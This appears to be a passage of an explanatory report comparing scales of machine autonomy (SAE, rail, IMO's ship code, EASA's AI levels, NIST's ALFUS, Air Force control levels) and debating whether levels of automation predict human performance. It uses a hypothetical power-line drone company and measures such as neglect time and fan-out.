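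The Code's definition of a control action covers the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, from acquiring information to acting. A ship's safety certificate comes with a summary of who does which task, and this gives an inspector much more to check than a single degree of autonomy would.

Under the Code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene, whatever its mode of operation. The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should always be able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions. This duty resembles that of a Level 3 car user, and it seems to rule out a ship whose operators are all allowed to sleep at the same time.

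IMO also addresses a request like the drone company's, but for ships. A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it runs. If an authority has approved the centre's operators to control one ship and the centre adds a second, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind that approval, even though neither ship has changed.

The Code is still voluntary. It covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). A working group was due to start planning a trial period in December 2026, and the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026).

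### Aircraft: how much authority the AI has

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems in aviation by their relationship with their users. EASA (2026) describes four broad levels, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest draft guidance, explains the finer divisions. At Level 0, software gathers and analyses information in the background. At Level 1A, the system improves a person's perception, and at 1B it helps them choose what to do. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person can override it at any time. At 2A it helps the person reach their own goal, and at 2B the two share a goal and work as a team. At Level 3, the system has full authority. At 3A a remote person can step in when alerted, and at 3B no person is involved.

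Every applicant describes the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics. The AI level and the harm a failure could cause determine how much more they must do to show that developers built the AI properly and that people can work with it safely. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot vital information may therefore need stronger evidence than a Level 2 system that performs a trivial task. Slides by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list six ethics objectives, of which three apply from Level 1 upward and three only from Level 2.

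The human-factors questions also change with the level. At 2B, the applicant has to consider how the person and the AI will communicate and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. At 3A, the person may be doing something else when an alert arrives, so the design has to give them a realistic chance to understand the problem and step in.

EASA also considers how people use a system's output. AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks everything they produce, but they need it if people rely on the output for safety without such a check. By the same reasoning, the drone company's crack-marking software would need little evidence while an engineer checks every photograph, and much more once the engineer stops.

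The labels have changed meaning. Aviation Week's undated *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes a 3A system as one that a human supervises and can override, and a 3B system as one that no human can override. In the 2026 draft, the person at 3A may just wait for an alert, a lighter duty than supervising, so an applicant who claims 3A has to name the edition.

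Most of this is not yet binding. EASA's second concept paper, published in March 2024, gives guidance on Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue that adds Level 3. The agency is also drafting formal rules, and its first proposal, in November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects by writing special conditions for them, so applicants can't ignore the guidance.

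### One drone on four scales

SAE's levels rank responsibility for the driving task, meaning who is supposed to perform it and who is supposed to take over. Legislators decide separately who is liable. Rail grades rank the jobs that staff still do, which in the upper grades determines who must be aboard. The maritime degrees mostly rank the presence of crew, but the highest degree is based on authority. EASA's levels rank authority throughout and do not specify who is responsible. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

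The first three scales don't apply to drones, but rating the power-line drone's flying on all four shows how much the scales differ. The EASA rating assumes that the flight software uses AI.

| Scale | Rating of the drone's flying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAE levels | 4, or 3 | It hovers safely by itself, but before the battery runs out someone may have to land it |
| Rail grades | 4 | It has no staff aboard |
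| Maritime degrees | 4, or 3 | It finds its own way round trees, unless the operator is steering |
| EASA levels | 2 | It selects and carries out manoeuvres, and its operator can override them |

The company could defend its "level 4" on three of these scales, for a different reason on each. Putting one operator in charge of five drones, as the company has requested, would not change those three ratings. But it could move the drones from Level 2 to Level 3A on EASA's scale if an operator who used to supervise every manoeuvre now waits for alerts.

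## Do levels predict how people perform?

The company's "level 4" would be more useful to the aviation authority if it predicted how well one operator will cope with five drones. Many human-factors researchers think a ranking of machines can support a similar prediction. They expect that the more a machine does, the better the team performs when the machine works normally and the worse the person copes when it fails.

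They compare machines by their *degree of automation*. A machine's degree rises if it has a higher level at any of the four stages Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, or if it takes over a later stage, provided no other level falls. Software that marks cracked insulators has a higher degree than software that only sharpens the photographs, and software that also orders the repairs has a still higher degree.

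The degree can't rank every pair of machines. For example, the collision-warning system and the train stop each have the higher level at two of the four stages.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In one of their examples, a more automated navigation aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate and lower their workload while it works, but their performance should drop more when it fails.

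Even if the effect is real, it is not reason enough alone to automate less. Suppose the drone company compares a program that highlights suspicious insulators with one that decides which to replace. On ordinary flights, operators miss 4 cracks in 100 with the first program and 2 with the second. When a fogged lens makes the software fail, they miss 20 in 100 with the first and 50 with the second. The second program still leads to fewer missed cracks overall if the lens fogs on fewer than one flight in 16. Working this out requires the size of each effect and the frequency of failures, which a ranking of the two programs doesn't provide.

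### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Wickens and colleagues tested the claim by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied if they did not differ statistically significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of conditions come in the same order in both. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher result, and −1 if it always goes with a lower one. If three designs, in order of increasing automation, have the lowest, highest and middle performance, two pairs agree and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

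| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Rose / no clear change / fell with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported. The other three results are less certain because only about half of the experiments found the expected change. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment in which people reacted slightly late after a breakdown counts as much as one in which they lost control completely, if both differences were statistically significant.

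Performance after a breakdown seemed to worsen at one point along the four stages, where the machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared designs on either side of that boundary. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible explanation is that people keep track of the situation when they choose their own actions and lose track when the machine chooses for them. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and overlapping teams ran both. The boundary is therefore a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weaker than an average of −0.90 makes it look.

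All 18 experiments are also more than a decade old, so their results may not apply to the AI agents that Feng and colleagues rank, which plan and write whole reports.

### Why taking over is hard

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from a machine the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In slides titled *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley attributes operators' loss of awareness to three things: they watch less carefully when they trust the machine, they receive less or different feedback, and they process information passively when they aren't doing the task. For example, an operator flying a drone by hand feels a gust in the controls, while a supervisor might see only that the drone is still on its route.

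*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. Two drones at the same level could therefore leave their operators differently prepared to take over, because one drone fails more often and keeps its operator alert.

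In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that rare interventions need more skill than routine operation. Designers automate what they understand well and leave people the cases they could not automate. The operator therefore takes over when something is already wrong, often after months without practice. Besides the current readings, experienced operators use predictions and decisions about the process that they have built up while running it. Someone who takes over suddenly has had no time to build these up. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators who drew on skills that their successors would never have the chance to learn.

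*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) describes a version of this problem in cars. Driver assistance handles frequent, minor hazards and leaves the harder ones to the driver. If drivers lose the skill to handle moderate hazards before engineers have automated the response to them, there is a period when neither the driver nor the car can handle them. The length of that period depends on how much drivers practice and how fast the engineering advances, and the car's level of automation measures neither.

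### Crews in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that the three of those four that measured awareness found no effect on it. But these studies were small. One had six participants and another had three per condition, so either could have missed a real effect.

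Jamieson and Skraaning had also worked with operators in nuclear power plant simulators. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), reanalyse several such studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. But the study did not vary the level of automation, so it can't show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

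A 2002 experiment varied the degree of automation using computerised operating procedures. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after failures. The slides' summary table lists the participants as licensed operators, but elsewhere the slides describe most of them as engineers, who worked alone rather than in crews.

The closest test with professionals is a second experiment from 2002, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, starting with a manual procedure. Every session began with a test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and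 closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the automated procedure could not continue. The experimenters then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak, followed by an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Each time, the crew had to close a separate block valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant.

Response time, task performance and workload did not change significantly with the degree of automation. Awareness rose as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack prediction, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. The operators' own impressions fitted the prediction better. With more automation, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying in the loop.

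Wickens and colleagues objected that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, whereas here a valve broke and the procedure system worked as designed. A working system that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response. This objection is only partly convincing, because real automation often goes wrong when equipment connected to it fails. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter fed wrong readings to a working autothrottle.

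Their more serious criticism concerns the awareness measure. After each session, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure may therefore partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, so a higher score is weak evidence that crews were following events better.

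Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference, and noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It therefore could not test both halves of the trade-off. They thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' impressions, but did not dispute how the experiment ordered its four degrees. Jamieson and Skraaning raised the doubts about coding, questioning whether the ranking method in the 2014 analysis could support its conclusions.

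In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The extra data largely answer the complaint about sample size, but they can't make up for the missing routine measure or fix the problems with the awareness questionnaire.

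Other studies in complex settings have had mixed results. Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. More automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Balfe and colleagues studied a different control task in *Impact of Automation*. They found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level. The results from the nuclear crews are a good reason not to assume that laboratory findings carry over to professionals, but they aren't enough to show that professionals are immune to the lumberjack effect.

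### The case for abandoning levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the Department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels direct attention to the machine and away from its collaboration with people. The task force's report prompted Bradshaw and colleagues to write about "seven deadly myths" of autonomy. Two of the myths are that autonomy varies along a single dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. Others concern what autonomy can replace, including the belief that full autonomy makes human collaboration unnecessary.

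In a 2018 critique, Kaber accepted that experiments had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep levels. He proposed making them more detailed and describing how people respond to each. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that the approach was still in its infancy, but they noted that this had been true for 65 years and doubted that more detail would help.

The case for abandoning levels rests on several premises, and the defenders have a better answer to some than to others.

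*Autonomy has more than one dimension.* The defenders largely accept this. Degree of automation already combines stages with levels, and Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Because autonomy has several dimensions, all machines can't be placed on one list. This is a weaker objection to comparing two versions of the same machine when one does at least as much as the other at every stage.

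*Real systems have no clear level.* A US aviation working group reported in 2013 that several airlines had defined levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in different combinations, which don't form a single scale from low to high. Jamieson and Skraaning found a similar problem when they reanalysed a 1998 nuclear experiment in which experts had classified six scenarios as high or low in automation. The two researchers tried to check the classification against records of which automatic devices had been active and for how long, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used.

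Endsley responds by treating the level as a choice that designers make for particular functions at particular times. On this view, an aircraft needs no overall level, just as a car has none under the SAE standard. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers who account for enough functions and circumstances end up describing one system at a time, and lose the general predictions that levels were supposed to provide.

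Levels of automation don't capture how people and automation collaborate. According to Kaber, Endsley maintained in her 2018 reply to him that levels are useful but that designers need a model with a broader range of factors. Her own model treats the level as one variable among several, including the interface and the way people interact with the automation. This is a reasonable defence of recording levels, but it implies that a level alone is a weak predictor of how well a team will work.

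*Levels fail to predict performance in complex work.* Wickens and colleagues regard this as an open question, and note that aviation accident reports often point to problems such as lost awareness. These reports show that such problems occur outside the laboratory, but not that they become more common as the degree of automation rises. Showing that would require knowing how many flights at each degree ended safely. Defenders of levels can fairly reply that a general tendency survives some exceptions, but a tendency with unknown exceptions is a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a particular control room.

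### Helping designers and predicting outcomes

Even if every premise were true, levels might still help designers without predicting anything. A list of levels can remind an engineer that a program could suggest an action instead of taking it. Kaber recommends using levels this way at the concept stage, to identify feasible divisions of work, and adding other methods as the design becomes more detailed. He also uses them to project outcomes, which requires the evidence that the two sides dispute.

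Designers disagree about whether levels help. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger described two well-known lists of levels and asked whether anyone found the concept useful. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, nobody said yes. But carmakers and regulators use SAE's levels every day to specify who is supposed to be driving. Neither fact is evidence for or against the lumberjack effect. The rule suggested earlier, that the operator must approve every deviation from a drone's route, doesn't depend on the effect either, because an inspector can enforce it without predicting anyone's performance.

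The level of automation is not enough to predict how people perform. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated driving find an unsuitable mental workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. If one kind of automation can produce both results, something other than its level must explain the difference.

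One candidate is transparency, meaning how clearly the machine shows what it is doing and why. Slides published by NASA suggest that transparency could reduce the harm from failures while keeping the benefits of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped with automation of individual plant components, but they could not reproduce the benefit in their third experiment, where the automation carried out procedures.

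The degree of automation is most useful to the drone authority for deciding what to test. If the company's software moves from marking cracks to ordering repairs, it crosses the boundary where the 2014 analysis found the worst effects. The authority could then require trials in which the software fails without warning while one operator supervises all five drones, and count the cracks the operator misses.

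## Autonomy as several dimensions

A household thermostat runs for months without anyone's attention. A Mars rover crosses ground that nobody has seen up close, but it follows plans from engineers on Earth. A surgical robot might plan and place stitches in soft tissue while a surgeon watches, approves each stitch and can stop the robot at any moment.

On Sheridan and Verplank's list, the surgical robot is at level 5 because it acts only with approval. The thermostat switches the boiler on without approval, which puts it at level 7 or higher. Ranking by who decides therefore places the thermostat above the surgical robot and alongside sophisticated machines that run unsupervised. A ranking by skill would reverse the order, but it would not show how closely the surgeon has to watch the robot.

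Antsaklis gives a better definition in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, where autonomy is the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, whatever the means. The thermostat is slightly autonomous by that definition, since it keeps a room warm through cold nights and open doors. The surgical robot probably ranks higher because living tissue moves and bleeds. The definition helps only a little, though, because the ranking still doesn't account for the surgeon's role.

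### The NIST framework

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began holding workshops at which government laboratories, military users and contractors tried to agree on a measure of autonomy for unmanned systems. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) published the results in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. They explain why they wanted more than one dimension with the example of a washing machine, which engineers don't consider highly autonomous even though nobody touches it during a wash.

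The framework has three axes: *mission complexity* (what the system can do), *environmental complexity* (where it can do it), and *human independence* (how little help it needs). The working group first called the whole measure "levels of autonomy", but later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "level of autonomy" for human independence alone.

Raters score mission complexity by how many layers of subtasks the mission has, how many decisions and kinds of knowledge it requires, and whether the machine has to work with others. They also consider the machine's level of situational awareness and how much of the mission it can carry out without an advance plan.

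Huang and colleagues propose measuring environmental complexity with a *solution ratio*, the number of choices open to a robot divided by the number that would serve its mission. A robot in a flat, empty field can go in any direction, so its ratio is 1. If only two of eight directions are passable, the ratio is 4, and if none is, it is infinite. The ratio doesn't capture some kinds of difficulty. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, so raters also judge how tight the fit is. A bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle counts as "highly restrictive". The score therefore depends on the vehicle as well as the environment, since a large vehicle can cross ditches that stop a small one but can't use a narrow bridge.

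Human independence also has several metrics, including the share of mission time that operators spend interacting with the machine, the share of the plan that people prepare beforehand, the operator's workload, and the kind of order a person gives, from moving a single actuator to assigning a whole mission. The first two can differ widely. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover during a drive, and the time operators spend interacting with it is close to zero. But people on Earth write much of the plan. Averaging the two metrics would give the rover a middling score and hide the difference between them.

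Each axis runs from 0 to 10, with these reference descriptions.

| Score | Mission | Environment | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Joint missions by teams of teams, planned entirely in real time | Fewest workable choices, most change and uncertainty | Almost no human interaction |
| 7–9 | Team missions, much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex, adversarial | Person sets strategic goals and interacts 6–35% of the time |
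| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle, limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple, medium risk | Person approves decisions and interacts 36–65% of the time |
| 1–3 | Tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple, low risk | Person decides and interacts 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

To rate a system, an evaluator breaks its mission into tasks and subtasks, scores the smallest ones on every relevant metric, and averages those scores to rate each larger task and then the whole mission. In Huang and colleagues' example of a vehicle that scouts a route, the subtask of moving to a safe distance scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2. They divide the weighted sum by the number of metrics, (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8, but they should have divided by the sum of the weights, 2.2, which gives 7.1. Their formula would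 give a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics an average of 11, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

They also doubted that averaging the scores is always right. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out sophisticated tactics, however well it plans them. If it scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactics, they would use the 2 rather than the average, 5.

The final step would combine the three axes into one number. Huang and colleagues allow this but consider the result oversimplified, and the test cases show why. The scores below are only illustrative. The surgical robot's independence score is based on how much of the time the surgeon interacts with it.

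| System | Mission | Environment | Human independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Mars rover | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Surgical robot | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.7 |

The three axes separate the thermostat from the surgical robot immediately, and the average makes them equal again.

The axes also overlap. A difficult environment usually makes a mission more complex, so averaging the axes can count the same difficulty twice. The working group considered merging the two but decided against it. Keeping them separate protects against a common error. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them at the drone company Exyn Technologies, point out that a robot can look highly autonomous in surroundings built to suit it.

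Huang and colleagues called their document an initial version and left many scales undefined. According to NIST, the group joined an SAE committee in January 2008.

### The Air Force's control levels

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory had a narrower aim. The Department of Defense wanted drones to replace crewed aircraft on any conceivable mission, and needed a way to track progress. Clough explains in a paper in NIST's *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (2002) that the metric had to fit on a couple of briefing slides, cover past and future aircraft, and be detailed enough to show what each research programme contributed.

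A month's search found only two candidates, both with three axes. One, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, rates how a machine moves, gets energy and protects itself. It can compare things as different as an ant, a person and a toaster, but every drone gets the same score on two of the axes because they all fly and carry fuel. The other, from Draper Laboratory, rates mobility control, task planning and situational awareness. When Clough's team tried it on a simple program for controlling several aircraft, the program reached the top of all three axes, so the scale could not distinguish it from more capable systems.

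The team's own Autonomous Control Levels run from 0, a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10. Their first chart also had three axes, but one mixed up cooperation with communication. A colleague then suggested measuring the software the way others measure pilots, since it was replacing one. The team switched to the four steps of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which US Air Force officer John Boyd developed to describe decisions in combat. An aircraft can therefore be at one level for observing and another for deciding.

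These steps closely resemble the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues published two years earlier. In a note, Clough admits that he at first missed Sheridan's levels because he had searched for "autonomy" and not "teleoperation".

The entries are more concrete than those on most lists. In the first chart, a level 2 aircraft can detect whether it has a fault, a level 3 aircraft can assess how serious the fault is, and a level 4 aircraft can determine whether it can continue. But levels 6 to 9 all involve several aircraft working together. A drone that inspects power lines alone would struggle to get past level 5, however good it was, because its job doesn't involve other aircraft.

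Clough reports that managers accepted the levels and that the levels worked well through one budget cycle. He helped develop them, so he isn't a neutral judge. The managers were also using them to plan research, where misplacing one drone on the chart matters less than it would in approving an aircraft.

### A score without a mission

Both schemes describe a system partly by its missions, which makes them laborious to apply. Huang and colleagues worried that rating a system over all its missions and environments would take enormous effort. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, tried to avoid this problem by leaving the mission out. They test the components of each part of a system's architecture and combine the results into one number, the "non-contextual autonomous potential", which runs from fully non-autonomous to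 fully autonomous.

An engineer can calculate such a score before the system has attempted any mission. The drawback is that a system that acts without help keeps its autonomy level even if it fails its mission, as RoboticLab's online teaching page *Autonomy levels* explains. On this view, a drone that inspects the wrong line by itself is as autonomous as one that inspects the right line. This use of the word is consistent, but an authority can't approve a drone on that basis.

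Durst, Gray and colleagues soon brought the mission back into the assessment in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (2014). They calculated a "mission performance potential" for a drone that tracks a target and compared it with field test results. RoboticLab notes that performance varies with the mission and can even fall as autonomy rises, so no single number for the machine could predict it.

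### How weights pick the winner

Anyone who combines several axes into a total has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose system A scores 9, 2 and 4 on three axes, and system B scores 4, 6 and 5. Both total 15 if the axes count equally, but A leads 24 to 19 if the first axis counts double.

| Weights on the three axes | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 6 | 4.75 |
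| ¼, ½, ¼ | 4.25 | 5.25 |

With equal weights, A and B tie. If the first axis gets half the weight, A wins, and if the second does, B wins. In general, A wins whenever five times the first weight exceeds four times the second plus the third. The composite score therefore depends on the weights as much as on the systems, and an applicant who sets the weights may be able to determine which system wins.

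Giving the dimensions equal weight is also a choice. Huang and colleagues ask whether scores of 5, 5 and 5 represent the same capability as 2, 5 and 8, or as 7, 2 and 6, since each set adds up to 15, but they leave the question open. An answer would have to state how much mission complexity is equivalent to one point of human independence, and there is no obvious reason that amount should be the same for a bomb-disposal robot and a lawnmower.

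Ranking systems by their lowest score requires no weights. A's lowest score is 2 and B's is 4, so B ranks higher. But this rule works only if a 2 on one axis is as bad as a 2 on another, and A's 9 has no effect on the result. The ranking is the same under any weights only when one system scores at least as high as the other on every axis, and in that case no total is needed.

### Profiles without a total

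The alternative is to report the separate scores without combining them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel do this for AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grading each agent on autonomy, efficacy (how much it can change its environment), goal complexity, and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). The four grades form an "agentic profile".

The thermostat would have high autonomy and very low levels of the other dimensions. The surgical robot would have low autonomy and generality but considerable efficacy, because a badly placed stitch can injure someone. The NIST framework has no separate axis for efficacy, though regulators clearly have an interest in how much damage a machine could do.

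Other frameworks use different dimensions. Lassiter and Bent use five: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency of memory, context and intent over time). NASA (2018) sorts autonomous capabilities under four headings and notes that driving across a planet's surface may require six capabilities, including sensing, hazard assessment and motion planning. Leaving out a dimension gives it a weight of zero, so a profile reduces the weighting problem but does not remove it.

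A score for a single dimension can also contain hidden weights. One measure that Lassiter and Bent describe, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. In ten opportunities, an agent that uses the best tool seven times and misuses a tool three times scores 0.4, the same as an agent that uses the best tool six times and ignores a better one four times. If misusing a tool can delete a customer's files, the second agent is much safer, but the index rates them equal because someone chose to penalize misusing a tool only twice as much as ignoring a better one.

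The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a simpler profile in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He objected that one-dimensional lists, such as Sheridan and Verplank's, lead designers to assume that more automation always means less human control. His scheme has two axes, computer automation and human control, and he argued that a good design can be high on both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses what to photograph and when.

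Shneiderman is right that a whole product can combine high automation with high human control. His camera example works because the camera and the photographer control different things. For any one decision at any one moment, more automation still largely means less human control, because a photographer who sets the exposure by hand has turned off the automatic exposure. The four-stage model can express much of the same point by giving each function its own level. Shneiderman's scheme is still useful to an authority that might otherwise treat "more automated" and "less supervised" as synonyms. His second axis, human control, needs careful rating, because the surgeon's power to stop the robot, like the drone operator's veto, counts as control only if it can be used in time.

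### Using a profile to decide

Profiles describe systems more accurately than ranks do, but they give raters more to disagree about. If two inspectors give the same score 90% of the time on each axis, and their disagreements on different axes are unrelated, they will match on all three axes for 73% of systems and on all five axes of a longer profile for only 59%. Interaction time is easier to agree on than workload, because raters can measure it with just a clock, whereas Huang and colleagues describe workload ratings as highly subjective. When inspectors disagree, they can at least see from their profiles which axes they scored differently, which they couldn't tell from totals alone.

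There is less evidence on whether profiles predict outcomes. Huang and colleagues postulate, without data, that risk grows with the gap between what a mission demands and what the system can do on any of the three axes. The idea is plausible, and it requires a profile because, in a total, a surplus on one axis could cancel a dangerous shortfall on another. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) is based on a similar comparison, between a robot's capabilities and performance requirements set in advance.

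Profiles are hardest to use for making decisions because they often don't show which of two systems ranks higher. An authority can get round this by setting a minimum for each dimension that matters to the job. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, sets separate minimum levels for different kinds of function in a hypothetical uncrewed aircraft that carries extra missiles for a crewed one. For teaming, the minimum is level 2, partial automation, because the aircraft only has to exchange data with the flight leader.

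Setting minimums involves value judgements, just as setting weights does. If the rule requires at least 4 on every axis, system B passes and A fails, while requiring 8 on the first axis reverses the result. But people can debate each minimum by looking at what the job requires, which is much harder with a weight of 0.25.

For the power-line drones, the authority could require a minimum environmental score that covers gusts, trees and cranes. It would more likely set a maximum for human independence, perhaps a different one for judging cracks than for flying, because it grants independence rather than rewarding it. These limits would be enough to approve or refuse the company's application. If two companies met every limit and only one could have the contract, someone would still have to decide which strengths matter more.

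## Measuring autonomy from operating records and code

A score from 0 to 10 depends on who gives it. Counting seconds, takeovers and software settings takes less judgement, because anyone with the system's logs and source code can repeat the count. These counts also have real units, so they can be added and divided. But they can also change because the machine is slower, the route is easier or the operator is tired, in which case they no longer measure autonomy alone.

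### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it. Their simplest example is a robot that drives in a set direction until it reaches a tree, then stops and waits for instructions. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can run without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring it back above that level. Together they give the *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can supervise at once:

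fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each power-line drone flies for 120 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 30 seconds to help it. While one drone flies without help, the operator has time to help four others. The fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5, the number of drones the company wants to give each operator.

With five drones, the operator never rests, since 30 seconds on each fills the whole 150-second cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four 80%, so by that standard the limit is three.

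The formula also assumes that help arrives at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time a drone spends waiting for attention (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 10 seconds, the result is 120/40 + 1 = 4. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Queues usually lengthen as a fleet grows, so a waiting time measured with two drones would be too short for five.

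To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Three people used each of four versions of a planning aid. Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out for the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Another version recommended changes to the schedule, and its users spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

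Each version had only three participants, so the percentages are rough. Every participant also had four drones, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could manage the predicted number. Olsen and Goodrich describe a more direct method, adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. It needs many trials, but the aviation authority could run it with three, four, five and six drones and count the missed cracks.

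A company can raise its fan-out by flying its drones more slowly, without improving them. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the place where it gets stuck, so its neglect time is longer. Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of the operator's help every 600 metres. Slowing it from 5 metres per second to 2.5 raises its neglect time from 120 seconds to 240, and the fan-out from 5 to 9. But nine slow drones inspect no more line per hour than five fast ones, because each 30 seconds of help still yields 600 metres of inspected line.

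Neglect time also depends on the operator. Researchers can give a robot a random task and time how long it makes progress with no operator, or they can watch people use the robot and time how long each person leaves it alone. The second method is more realistic, but Olsen and Goodrich note that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner, which makes the same robot look less autonomous. A tired operator who steps in less often would have the opposite effect.

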